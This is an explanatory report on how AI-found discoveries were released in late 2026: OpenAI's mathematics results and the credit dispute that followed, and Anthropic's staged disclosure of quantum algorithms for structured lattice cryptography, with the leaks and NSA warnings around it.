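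The nearest thing to a US rule on AI-made discoveries emerged in December, after AI work on lattice cryptography alarmed the government. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused sensitive AI research on cryptography at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. *AI Found Weaknesses In Encryption Protecting Data* (2026), an International Business Times article that retells a Reuters report, says the agency was also considering whether to require security clearances for researchers doing sensitive work, limit commercial users' ability to look for weaknesses in encryption with AI, and get priority access to significant findings. The clearance requirement would be the toughest US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s.

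The pauses reportedly began before the proposals became public. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the effort to "a secret regulatory regime." The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

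It was unclear whether any of the proposals would become mandatory. Unlike a secrecy order, they could prevent a discovery and would not depend on a patent application. A clearance requirement would also exclude most foreign researchers, since the government normally grants clearances only to US citizens. Priority access could give the NSA time to help repair a weakness, or to exploit it against other countries before they knew about it. But the agency has no authority over a laboratory in China, and a request to three companies does not bind a mathematician who runs an open model on a university's computers.

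## The 2026 dispute over AI results in mathematics

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI fell out with many mathematicians over how it had obtained and released its results. This happened even though mathematics should be the easiest field in which to publish AI discoveries, since most theorems pose no danger and a company gains little by hiding them.

### From the Jacobian conjecture to Navier–Stokes

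Mathematicians were already trying to agree on rules. In June, 16 of them published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, with recommendations for researchers, institutions, governments and companies. It leaves mathematicians free to decide whether to use AI. Gizmodo reports that it had more than 130 signatories when it came out and that the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. In a response titled *The Leiden Declaration*, the critic profbachman argues that the declaration describes mathematicians' values well, but that its recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than to preserve those values.

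In July Levent Alpöge tweeted that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had disproved it with one of Anthropic's models, as Smithsonian Magazine notes. The conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map must undo the first. A counterexample is easy to check without a journal or access to the model. A computer multiplies out the determinant, then confirms that two different inputs give the same output, which means that nothing could undo the map.

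On 1 August OpenAI released ten results of its own, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. That month leading mathematicians met at the company's San Francisco offices, where Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics". Litt saw a chance that high-quality research and human expertise in mathematics would both disappear, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

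The Navier–Stokes result followed on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, checked in Lean, that it does not always do so. In the solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up. Its speed grows without limit in a finite time, while its energy stays finite. The equations stop describing a real fluid at that point, because no real fluid can move infinitely fast.

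About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once. They found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and formalising it took another 17 hours. OpenAI told reporters that this cost millions of dollars. Willison (2026) estimated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the text the agents wrote for all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounts for about $6.5 million of that.

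### The complaints about the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI began this work because its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They used their new model to try to solve all the open ones. The rumour was wrong. It came from the work of Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. Many mathematicians saw that problem as a step towards Navier–Stokes.

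According to Willison's summary of Buckmaster's account, the pair had worked for almost a year, with a lot of help from Claude and from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and had their breakthrough on 15 August. They published hurriedly on 7 September, the night before OpenAI's announcement.

Scientific American reported Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI had sent its first prompt only after it heard of the pair's work. OpenAI largely confirms this but says it learned only later whose work the rumour was about. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's explanation: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

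He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. The company told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. OpenAI later wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work. It said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

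The third complaint was about credit. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, had wanted to exclude Alpöge as an author because he worked for Anthropic. OpenAI says it offered to recognise the pair's priority in a joint announcement.

Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI's model solved a different version of the Euler problem by entirely different means, according to Bubeck, but that its Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. Two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, originally developed that method, so both groups could have got it from them. There is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI scooped the pair on Navier–Stokes but only weak evidence that it copied them. An independent assessor might settle the question of copying if allowed to search the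 training data for the pair's drafts.

Other scientists have the same worry about their own drafts. According to Axios, OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, but people with personal accounts have to opt out.

### The medallists' declaration and the advisory group

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration on 11 September. Terence Tao posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The medallists argued that AI companies were harming mathematics by using its problems as a benchmark.

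Ten days later OpenAI's Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence disclosed that the same model had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems. The company published the solutions 15 days after that, on 6 October. Until then, mathematicians knew that many open problems had been solved but couldn't tell whether the ones they were working on were among them.

OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its members include Tim Gowers, the physicist Edward Witten and Martin Hairer, who had also signed the medallists' declaration. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), Hairer writes that members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on their public statements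 apart from confidentiality. AGMAI has no power over companies' decisions, but another member, Melanie Matchett Wood, said it would advise any AI company that needed it, as The Harvard Crimson reports in *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026).

The group asked mathematicians how OpenAI should release the results and received more than 600 replies. On 29 September it published recommendations that it said a clear plurality of respondents supported. A plurality can be less than half. People with strong feelings were probably more likely to reply, so the survey may not represent mathematicians as a whole.

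### The release of 6 October

A week later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives most of these figures for the first four days. The counts of solved problems are OpenAI's own.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | About 4,000 |
| Families of results | 372, or 9% of the problems tried |
| Problems fully solved | 63% of the families, or about 234 |
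| Special cases solved | 27% of the families, or about 100 |
| Manuscripts with a Lean proof | 300 of 719, or 42% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn | 3 |
| Manuscripts repaired | 14 |
| Average computing per result | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro, or very roughly $100 to $1,000 |

If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole project cost between $400,000 and $4 million, comparable to the cost of Navier–Stokes alone. The success rate was far below the 45% OpenAI had announced earlier, but such rates depend heavily on which problems a company chooses.

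OpenAI withdrew the three papers because of a sign error, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but few people could have read much of the material in four days. Leech and colleagues add that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the Lean proofs matched the original problems.

The most famous result is the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It limits the error in the estimate of the number of primes up to *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8), whereas the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly the square root of *x*. For primes up to a trillion, the weaker limit is about 32 billion, almost as many as there are primes, so it is useless at that size. But nobody had previously proved a limit with any fixed power below 1. The proof passed Lean's checks, and the formal statement is nine lines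 long, so experts can easily check that the statement expresses the right theorem.

Other results are harder to judge. One 62-page paper deals with whether an algorithm could tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other papers from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. A mistake in either would undermine this proof too.

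### What the advisory group asked for and what OpenAI published

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes papers that a mathematician fully understands from papers that nobody fully understands. For the first kind, it recommends the usual customs of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. The group's more detailed requests are for the second kind.

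| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use | Continued, and said it was working to release the model |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Released them 15 days after announcing that it had more than 100 |
| Cite earlier work and write readable papers | Promised to improve both in future releases |
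| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, while looking at alternatives |
| For each result, give the model's name, prompts, a summary of its reasoning, time and cost | Gave prompts and summaries for ten results and an average for computing; did not name the model |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Formalised 42%, with more to come |
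| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones it failed to solve | Gave the number of problems tried |
| Pay for work on understanding the results, through existing non-profit bodies | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI did much more to help people check whether the theorems are true than to help them judge the model. It published prompts for fewer than 3% of the families, and the overall failure rate of 91% doesn't show what kinds of problem the model can't solve. The company had only a week to act on the advice, which may explain some of the gaps, but it chose the date itself.

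### Whether OpenAI should have done the work

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company wants to extend human knowledge and give scientists better tools, and that it has to test unreleased models on mathematics and other sciences to develop those tools. When it published the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI gave the further reason that the world should know how fast AI is improving. A practical argument for release is that a company that hides a solution lets other people waste years on a solved problem.

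The advisory group accepts much of this. It asked companies to stop these tests, but its first principle is that significant results should come out as soon as possible. Its main condition is that if a company publishes proofs nobody understands, it must help people understand them, without directing how they do it. The mathematician Capucci (2026) liked the advice, including the point that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models.

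The medallists argue that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. If AI can produce the answer without this process, the number of solved problems no longer shows how much anyone understands. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground". They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving too little time to credit earlier work.

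Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits their argument, since hardly anyone can follow it yet. But OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices had a human explanation within three weeks, so an AI proof can lead to understanding quickly. Much depends on whether explaining results remains slow human work or AI becomes good at that too. Not all the medallists are pessimistic. Yu Deng, who signed the declaration, thinks mathematicians will develop new theories while AI handles technical details, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

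The Association for Human Mathematics thinks OpenAI should not have done the work at all. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) points out that mathematicians had not asked for the work and denies that the release advances mathematics. It calls the publication of over 700 files "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company.

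The association accuses OpenAI of ignoring the "central premise" of the advisory group's position. OpenAI did reject the group's opening request, but the group wrote the rest of its advice for companies that would carry on anyway.

A simpler objection to the association's view is that nobody needs permission to prove a theorem. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), gives a possible reply. He describes open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries and that gives their field structure and long-term goals. On this view, a company that solves hundreds of them at once uses up something that others made. He compares the release to a tsunami that left no time to prepare.

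Releasing the results more slowly, at one family a day, would have taken OpenAI until October 2027, and people would have kept working on solved problems in the meantime. OpenAI could have avoided most of that wasted work by first publishing a list of the problems it had solved, then releasing the proofs gradually.

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry took a more cooperative position at a meeting at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends lasting partnerships between universities, companies and government, guided by mathematicians. It also urges universities to change what they reward, because the relative value of different kinds of mathematical work is changing fast.

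### Mathematicians who welcomed the results

Many mathematicians admired the results, including some who disliked how OpenAI had released them. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that if a person had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, it would be "an instant Fields Medal" (The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026)). Tim Santens had considered such a result "complete science fiction".

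Roman Sauer found that OpenAI's model had used his favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics, in "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. He concluded that mathematicians should greatly broaden their idea of what they do, rather than retreat to whatever AI can't do yet. His example is some evidence against the fear that people can learn nothing from AI proofs.

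Xiaolei Wu saw that the list included almost all the major open problems in his field, group theory. He had expected this to happen about a year later. Nicholas Williams welcomed the many new facts but was sad that solving problems would no longer distinguish mathematicians from other people. He added that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are.

These are first impressions from the two or three days after the release, so they are better evidence of how surprising the results were than of how useful they will be.

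### Why mathematicians might stop sharing problems

On the day OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, Tao argued that AI has made so many problems easy that promising questions are now scarcer than the ability to answer them. In his view, mathematicians have a reason to keep their best ideas to themselves if even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can attract a huge AI effort. Such secrecy would reverse centuries of open science. He thinks the companies make this worse by hiding their failures, because nobody can then tell which problems AI still cannot solve.

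The formula for a race between laboratories shows how AI changes the incentive to share a problem. Suppose a mathematician working alone would need two years, on average, to solve a problem that nobody else is working on. If she describes it at a conference, colleagues' suggestions halve that time, but a rival also hears about it. If the rival is a person who would need four years on average, she has an 80% chance of being first. If the rival is a company whose AI would need a month, her chance is about 8%. If she describes the problem, the public gets the answer sooner in the second case, but she has little reason to describe it.

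Individuals can also use AI to work on open problems. Dave Anderson, a mathematician at Ohio State University, asked Claude to pick three promising problems from a public list in his field, algebraic combinatorics. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026), he reports that Claude and ChatGPT produced solutions to two of them in a couple of hours each. His prompts contained no mathematics and mostly told the models to keep going. He had not checked the solutions, but thought he might well have recommended them for peer review. He calls a list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field". Since anyone can do the same with public models, persuading OpenAI to stop would not remove the danger.

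The clearest parallel outside mathematics is computer security. Willison cites Anil Madhavapeddy's warning that a rumour of a flaw is now enough for someone to find it, because they can have AI agents look for it.

Researchers have studied scooping between people in more detail. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein examined races between structural biologists working on the same protein. Losing teams received about 20% fewer citations than the winners and were slightly less likely to publish at all. Most of the scientists they surveyed in the field overestimated the damage, so fear of scooping may change behaviour more than the actual damage justifies. An AI company could do more damage than a rival team did in these races, though, because it can solve a problem when the person working on it has barely started.

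There is little direct evidence so far that AI has made mathematicians more secretive, and Tao's argument is a prediction. John Walsh and Wei Hong compared surveys of scientists from 1966 and 1998 and found that secrecy had grown along with competition. Their finding makes the prediction plausible but is not evidence about AI's effect. Researchers could test the prediction by comparing how many new problems mathematicians add to public lists, or how often they give talks about unfinished work, before and after September 2026.

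Fear of being scooped can also make people publish sooner, as Buckmaster and Alpöge did. That would keep results public but could lower their quality. In another study, Hill and Stein found that structural biologists finished their most competitive projects faster but did them less well. Mathematicians might publish results quickly but hide the questions and half-formed ideas that come before them.

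### Rediscovery, leaks and outside checks

The dispute bears on three of the four questions that divide supporters of openness from supporters of secrecy. It has little bearing on the fourth, whether attackers or defenders gain more, because a theorem about fluids or primes helps neither much.

The dispute matters most as evidence of how soon others would find a result. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes four days after hearing a false rumour, and on the way its agents solved a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours. This was not quite independent rediscovery, because OpenAI knew from the rumour where to look. A company that withholds a dangerous discovery may therefore also need to hide that it has one. Even a public warning without details could shorten the time to rediscovery from months to days, at least for a rival with a very strong model and millions of dollars to spend.

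News of the pair's breakthrough on 15 August also leaked quickly, reaching OpenAI in garbled form within 17 days, even though only two people had done the work. This shows that even a small team can fail to keep a result secret. It is weak evidence about how long a company could protect something dangerous, because mathematicians gossip about good results and the pair were not guarding a military secret.

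The advisory group was only a partial check on OpenAI's decisions. It published its advice, which let everyone compare OpenAI's actions with what mathematicians had asked for. But it could not stop the tests or make OpenAI publish the prompts for the other 362 families of results, and outsiders still can't check whether Buckmaster's drafts helped to train the model.

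## The lattice cryptography results of November 2026

The theorems that OpenAI released in October gave attackers nothing to use, but in November Anthropic had to decide how to publish AI-found results about lattice cryptography, which companies and governments are adopting to protect data from future quantum computers. It chose *staged disclosure*, sharing the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November, briefing the US government, and publishing four papers on 30 November. Before the papers came out, rumours spread that AI had broken the encryption people use every day, and the title of the main paper leaked.

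Anthropic had handled an earlier result the same way. According to Anthropic, one of its researchers worked with the model Claude Mythos Preview to find a faster attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The company told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the government and industry partners, and published in July. HAWK was still a proposal, though, while millions of people already used lattice cryptography in their browsers and messaging apps.

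### What lattice problems protect

When a browser connects to a website, the two have to agree on a secret key while strangers may be listening. Older methods rely on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. RSA, for example, is secure only as long as nobody can quickly split a very large number into its two prime factors. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could do this efficiently. Nobody has built one that is large enough. Recht (2026) says in *Cryptopocalypse* that engineers have never used a quantum computer to factor a number larger than 15, and that the prospect of such a machine doesn't frighten him. Others worry because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later.

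Cryptographers have therefore developed *post-quantum* methods, which run on ordinary computers but should resist quantum ones. Many of these hide a secret in equations with small errors. Suppose the secret is a pair of numbers, x = 3 and y = 5. The owner takes the exact equations 2x + 3y = 21 and 5x + y = 20, changes each total by 1, and publishes 2x + 3y ≈ 22 and 5x + y ≈ 19. Anyone could solve these two by trial and error, but with hundreds of unknowns there are too many possibilities to try. The usual method of combining equations also fails, because it magnifies the errors until they obscure the answer.

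A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. The exact answers to the equations correspond to a point on the grid, and the published answers correspond to a point close by. An attacker who finds the grid point nearest to the published one learns the secret. Finding it is easy on a two-dimensional grid like graph paper but extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions.

In an *unstructured* lattice, all the coefficients in the equations are random. With 256 unknowns and 256 equations, there are 65,536 coefficients. In a *structured* lattice, the 256 coefficients of the first equation determine all the others, because each equation uses the same numbers in a shifted order, with some signs changed. This saves a lot of data, but an attacker might be able to exploit the pattern.

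In August 2024 the US standards agency NIST adopted two structured systems, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Most browsers and web servers now support ML-KEM, and Signal and iMessage use it, as Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. According to Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025), agreeing on a key with the middle version of ML-KEM requires sending 2,272 bytes, compared with 64 for a modern method of the older kind. FrodoKEM, an unstructured system of similar strength, requires about 31,000 bytes.

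Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, asked people in 2022 why they didn't just accept the larger keys. In *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), he says he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

### What the algorithm does

Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some structured lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time. This means that the number of steps grows faster than polynomially but slower than exponentially with the size of the problem, *n*. A polynomial algorithm takes about *n* to a fixed power, such as *n*³, while an exponential one takes roughly 2 to the power *n*. In the simplest quasi-polynomial case, the number of steps is *n* to the power log *n*, so the power rises slowly as *n* grows.

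| Size *n* | Polynomial: *n*³ | Quasi-polynomial: *n*^(log₂ *n*) | Exponential: 2^*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^24 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^30 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |

If an attacker's work grows exponentially with *n*, adding 10 to *n* makes an attack about 1,000 times as hard. With the quasi-polynomial formula, someone designing encryption would have to raise *n* from 256 to about 389 to get the same increase. Longer keys would therefore add much less security against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed.

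*Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the results with unreleased Claude models. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who saw the paper early, said the main result appeared to have come entirely from prompting Claude (Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026)). If so, the work comes close to *automated research*, but readers of the paper can't tell how many attempts failed or how much Anthropic's staff guided the model.

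### Why the standards still stand

The table could give the impression that ML-KEM is broken, because ML-KEM uses *n* = 256 and large computer clusters can manage 2^64 steps. But the table leaves out part of the real cost. ML-KEM builds its equations from blocks of size *n*, and the number of blocks, called the *rank* (*k*), is 2, 3 or 4 depending on the version. The running time of the new algorithm is roughly

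n^(p(k) × log n)

where *p* is a polynomial, so the rank increases the exponent too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p*(*k*) is *k*⁴. At *n* = 256 the cost would be 2^(64 × 16), or 2^1,024, for a rank of 2 and 2^5,184 for a rank of 3.

The formula comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of cryptographers that formed in 2026 to assess AI results about encryption. Anthropic had shared its findings with several members, who used AI models to improve the attack and estimate how many operations it would take. They published their conclusions on the same day as the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. The observable universe contains about 2^266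 atoms. Older attacks on the standards need vastly fewer operations but are still far from feasible.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by increasing *k* while *n* stays at 256, so the new algorithm has no advantage against their larger versions either. FN-DSA, a related signature system, instead increases *n* from 512 to 1,024, so it might be the first to be weakened if someone improves the algorithm. Ryan says the current result doesn't break FN-DSA.

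CIRG expects improvements in the near future. Anthropic tested whether it could turn the method into a practical threat and could not, but a stronger model may get further. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update in which Aaronson writes that the danger may depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the effect of the rank.

For now CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum systems, because a quantum computer could break the older ones with far less effort. By published estimates, it would need a few billion basic operations, or about 2^32, to break a standard RSA key. The group also recommends hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both. Aaronson notes that people who use structured lattices today apparently don't rely on them alone.

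### Unstructured lattices and failed attacks

The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, and CIRG agrees that some of the findings strengthen the theory behind them. Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. It also mentions that an OpenAI result has led to slightly faster attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattices, at least in theory.

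A failed attack is stronger evidence that a system is secure when the attacker tried harder. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a system has a serious weakness. If an AI search would find such a weakness 90% of the time and finds nothing, the chance drops to about 2%. If the search would find it only 5% of the time, the chance is still about 19%. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they put into each.

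Companies may be reluctant to publish failed attacks, since a record of them would show competitors what the companies' models can't do. It could also draw attackers' attention to the approaches the companies considered most promising. But people have to choose cryptographic systems they can trust for decades, and at present they see mainly the attacks that worked. Sharing the failures with a group like CIRG first would avoid most of the risk.

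### How the secret leaked

Rumours that AI companies could break RSA began circulating on X in October, before Anthropic shared the lattice results with CIRG's members. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that the companies had one or more major undisclosed results in cryptography, but he was much less confident about what the results were. *Nature* could not confirm the rumours, and *The Guardian* found that no company had announced anything about encryption (America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026)).

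On 27 November, Aaronson wrote in *Every call* (2026) that he had specific information about a coming theoretical breakthrough that would not endanger any system in use. He had also heard many rumours of dangerous breaks, but had nothing specific to support them.

The main paper's title leaked because Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a *cryptographic hash* of it to prove he knew the secret without revealing it. A hash is a code computed from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Recovering a long random text from its hash is impractical, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether the codes match. Michael DeBono used the AI models Gemini and Fable to generate plausible titles until one matched.

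Titles of technical papers are easy to guess because they use standard phrases. If a title has eight parts and a guesser has ten options for each, there are 100 million possible titles. A computer that tests a million a second would try them all in 100 seconds. Hoskinson could have prevented such guessing by adding a long random number to the title before hashing it, then publishing the title and number later. A company that publishes the hash of a withheld discovery should do the same, especially if the description of the discovery is short enough to guess.

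The title gave experts the type of algorithm, the need for a quantum computer and the kinds of lattice involved. Anthropic published later that day, so rivals had no time to use the information. If Anthropic had planned to keep the method secret for a year, the title alone could have helped rivals narrow their search for it.

### Whether the two-week delay was worth it

The delay gave CIRG's members time to estimate the cost of the attack before the public heard about it. Without their estimate, some administrators might have rushed to replace ML-KEM. Ryan thinks that changing encryption in a hurry is more likely to expose data by mistake than keeping ML-KEM. Waiting also meant that Anthropic could have changed its plans if the reviewers had found a way to make the attack practical.

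Reviewers might have found an error too. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a paper claiming a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which would have been an even bigger threat. Two researchers independently found a flaw, and Chen withdrew the claim within days. An AI company could avoid such an alarm by having experts check a result privately, but Chen's case also shows how quickly experts can check a public one.

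One argument against the delay is that defenders could do little in two weeks. An executive order from June gives US agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange on their most important systems and until 2035 to finish the transition. Attackers couldn't have used the paper either, since they would need a quantum computer that doesn't exist. Aaronson says he doesn't understand why Anthropic didn't release the paper once rumours had started, since the threat wasn't imminent. In the meantime, people worried about RSA, which the paper doesn't affect.

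Delaying publication also gives an advantage to people who already know the result. Cryptocurrencies depend on digital signatures, so early news of a cryptographic result could be very valuable to anyone who trades them. That advantage may be acceptable when the delay gives people time to repair a software flaw, but nobody had to repair anything here. A company in Anthropic's position could limit its briefings to people whose help it needs to assess the result.

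Critics blamed Aaronson for the alarm, and Recht called the rumour-mongering irresponsible. Aaronson replied that he had only refused to lie when readers asked him what he knew. A company that briefs academics should probably agree with them in advance on what they may say, because a refusal to answer can also start a rumour.

Companies have a reason not to publish whenever rumours begin. If they quickly published every harmless result that was rumoured, their silence about another result would suggest that it was dangerous. Anyone could also force a result into the open by starting a rumour. But Anthropic could have eased fears about RSA by describing the result in a sentence, without publishing the method. The time before 25 November is easy to justify as review, but the last five days are harder to justify if the reviewers already knew that the attack was impractical.

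### What is known about encryption in use

| Claim | What was public in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A quantum algorithm greatly reduces how fast the difficulty of some structured lattice problems grows | Anthropic has published the papers and proofs |
| AI has broken ML-KEM or ML-DSA | False: at the sizes in use, the new attack costs far more than older ones |
| AI companies have found something that affects encryption in use | US agencies said so on 2 December, without details |
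| AI has found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA | No company has announced this, and the rumour has no named source |
| Someone has proved P = NP, which would mean that many seemingly hard problems have fast solutions | Nobody has published a proof, and Aaronson says a November result on a related question is a step towards proving the opposite |

The NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat. The statement reopened the question of what else the companies knew. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting data to decrypt later. That evening eight companies,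 including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, urged everyone to move to NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible.

Chowdhary writes that Anthropic's lattice results contributed to the agencies' warning, but Matishak and Martin (2026) say in *Feds* that it wasn't clear whether the warning referred to those results. The NSA mentioned several companies, and in its guidance it still directs organisations to the lattice-based standards, which would be odd if lattices were its main worry. The NSA also tells operators of sensitive government systems to remove several older methods that are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. It doesn't say that anyone has broken these methods, and current rules already don't allow them on those systems.

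The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare added to the suspicion by saying there are things worse than cracking RSA. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, advised readers to upgrade their encryption but put off a full account until the situation was clearer. The reported pauses in AI research on cryptography would also make more sense if the government knew of something more urgent than the lattice algorithm, though the NSA disputes those reports.

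None of this shows that anyone can break RSA. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too recommended moving quickly to new algorithms. Some reporting overstated the evidence. Tangermann's article (2026) is headlined *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, but it says that no AI company has publicly announced a way to crack encryption such as RSA.

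### If AI found a practical attack on RSA

The lattice result was a fairly easy test of staged disclosure because it was harmless for the time being. A practical attack on RSA would be much harder to handle. The four questions that divide supporters of openness from supporters of secrecy help explain why.

Rivals were unlikely to find the result within two weeks. The chance that none would was 93% if they needed six months on average, and 79% even if they needed only two. With an attack on RSA, a company might want to keep the method secret for years while people replaced their encryption, but rivals with similar models would probably find it before then. If several companies had the method, the unilateralist's curse would add to the risk, since the company most optimistic about publishing could publish it on its own.

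Defenders gain more than attackers from learning about the lattice algorithm because they can choose more cautious systems long before anyone has a suitable quantum computer. If an attack on RSA worked on ordinary computers, however, attackers could use it at once against every system that had not switched, and nobody could protect messages that spies had already recorded. A medical record that is sent with RSA encryption in 2030 and must stay private for 20 years is safe only if nobody can break RSA before 2050. A company that found such an attack would therefore have a strong case for warning people to switch while withholding the method.

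As far as anyone knows, the lattice method stayed private until publication, but news that a major result existed leaked within nine days of the briefing, and the title leaked on the fourteenth. News of an attack on RSA would tempt more people to leak or sell it, so a company would have to brief far fewer people to keep it secret. But the people who fix the software behind websites, banks and phones can't prepare unless someone tells them what to replace.

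CIRG was a better check on Anthropic than the mathematicians' advisory group had been on OpenAI. Its members studied the attack before publication and independently estimated the resources it would require. Anyone can compare their assessment with the papers. But Anthropic chose whom to consult and which results to show them. The public has no such assessment of the discoveries that the agencies mentioned on 2 December, and has to rely on the agencies' statement that the threat isn't immediate.
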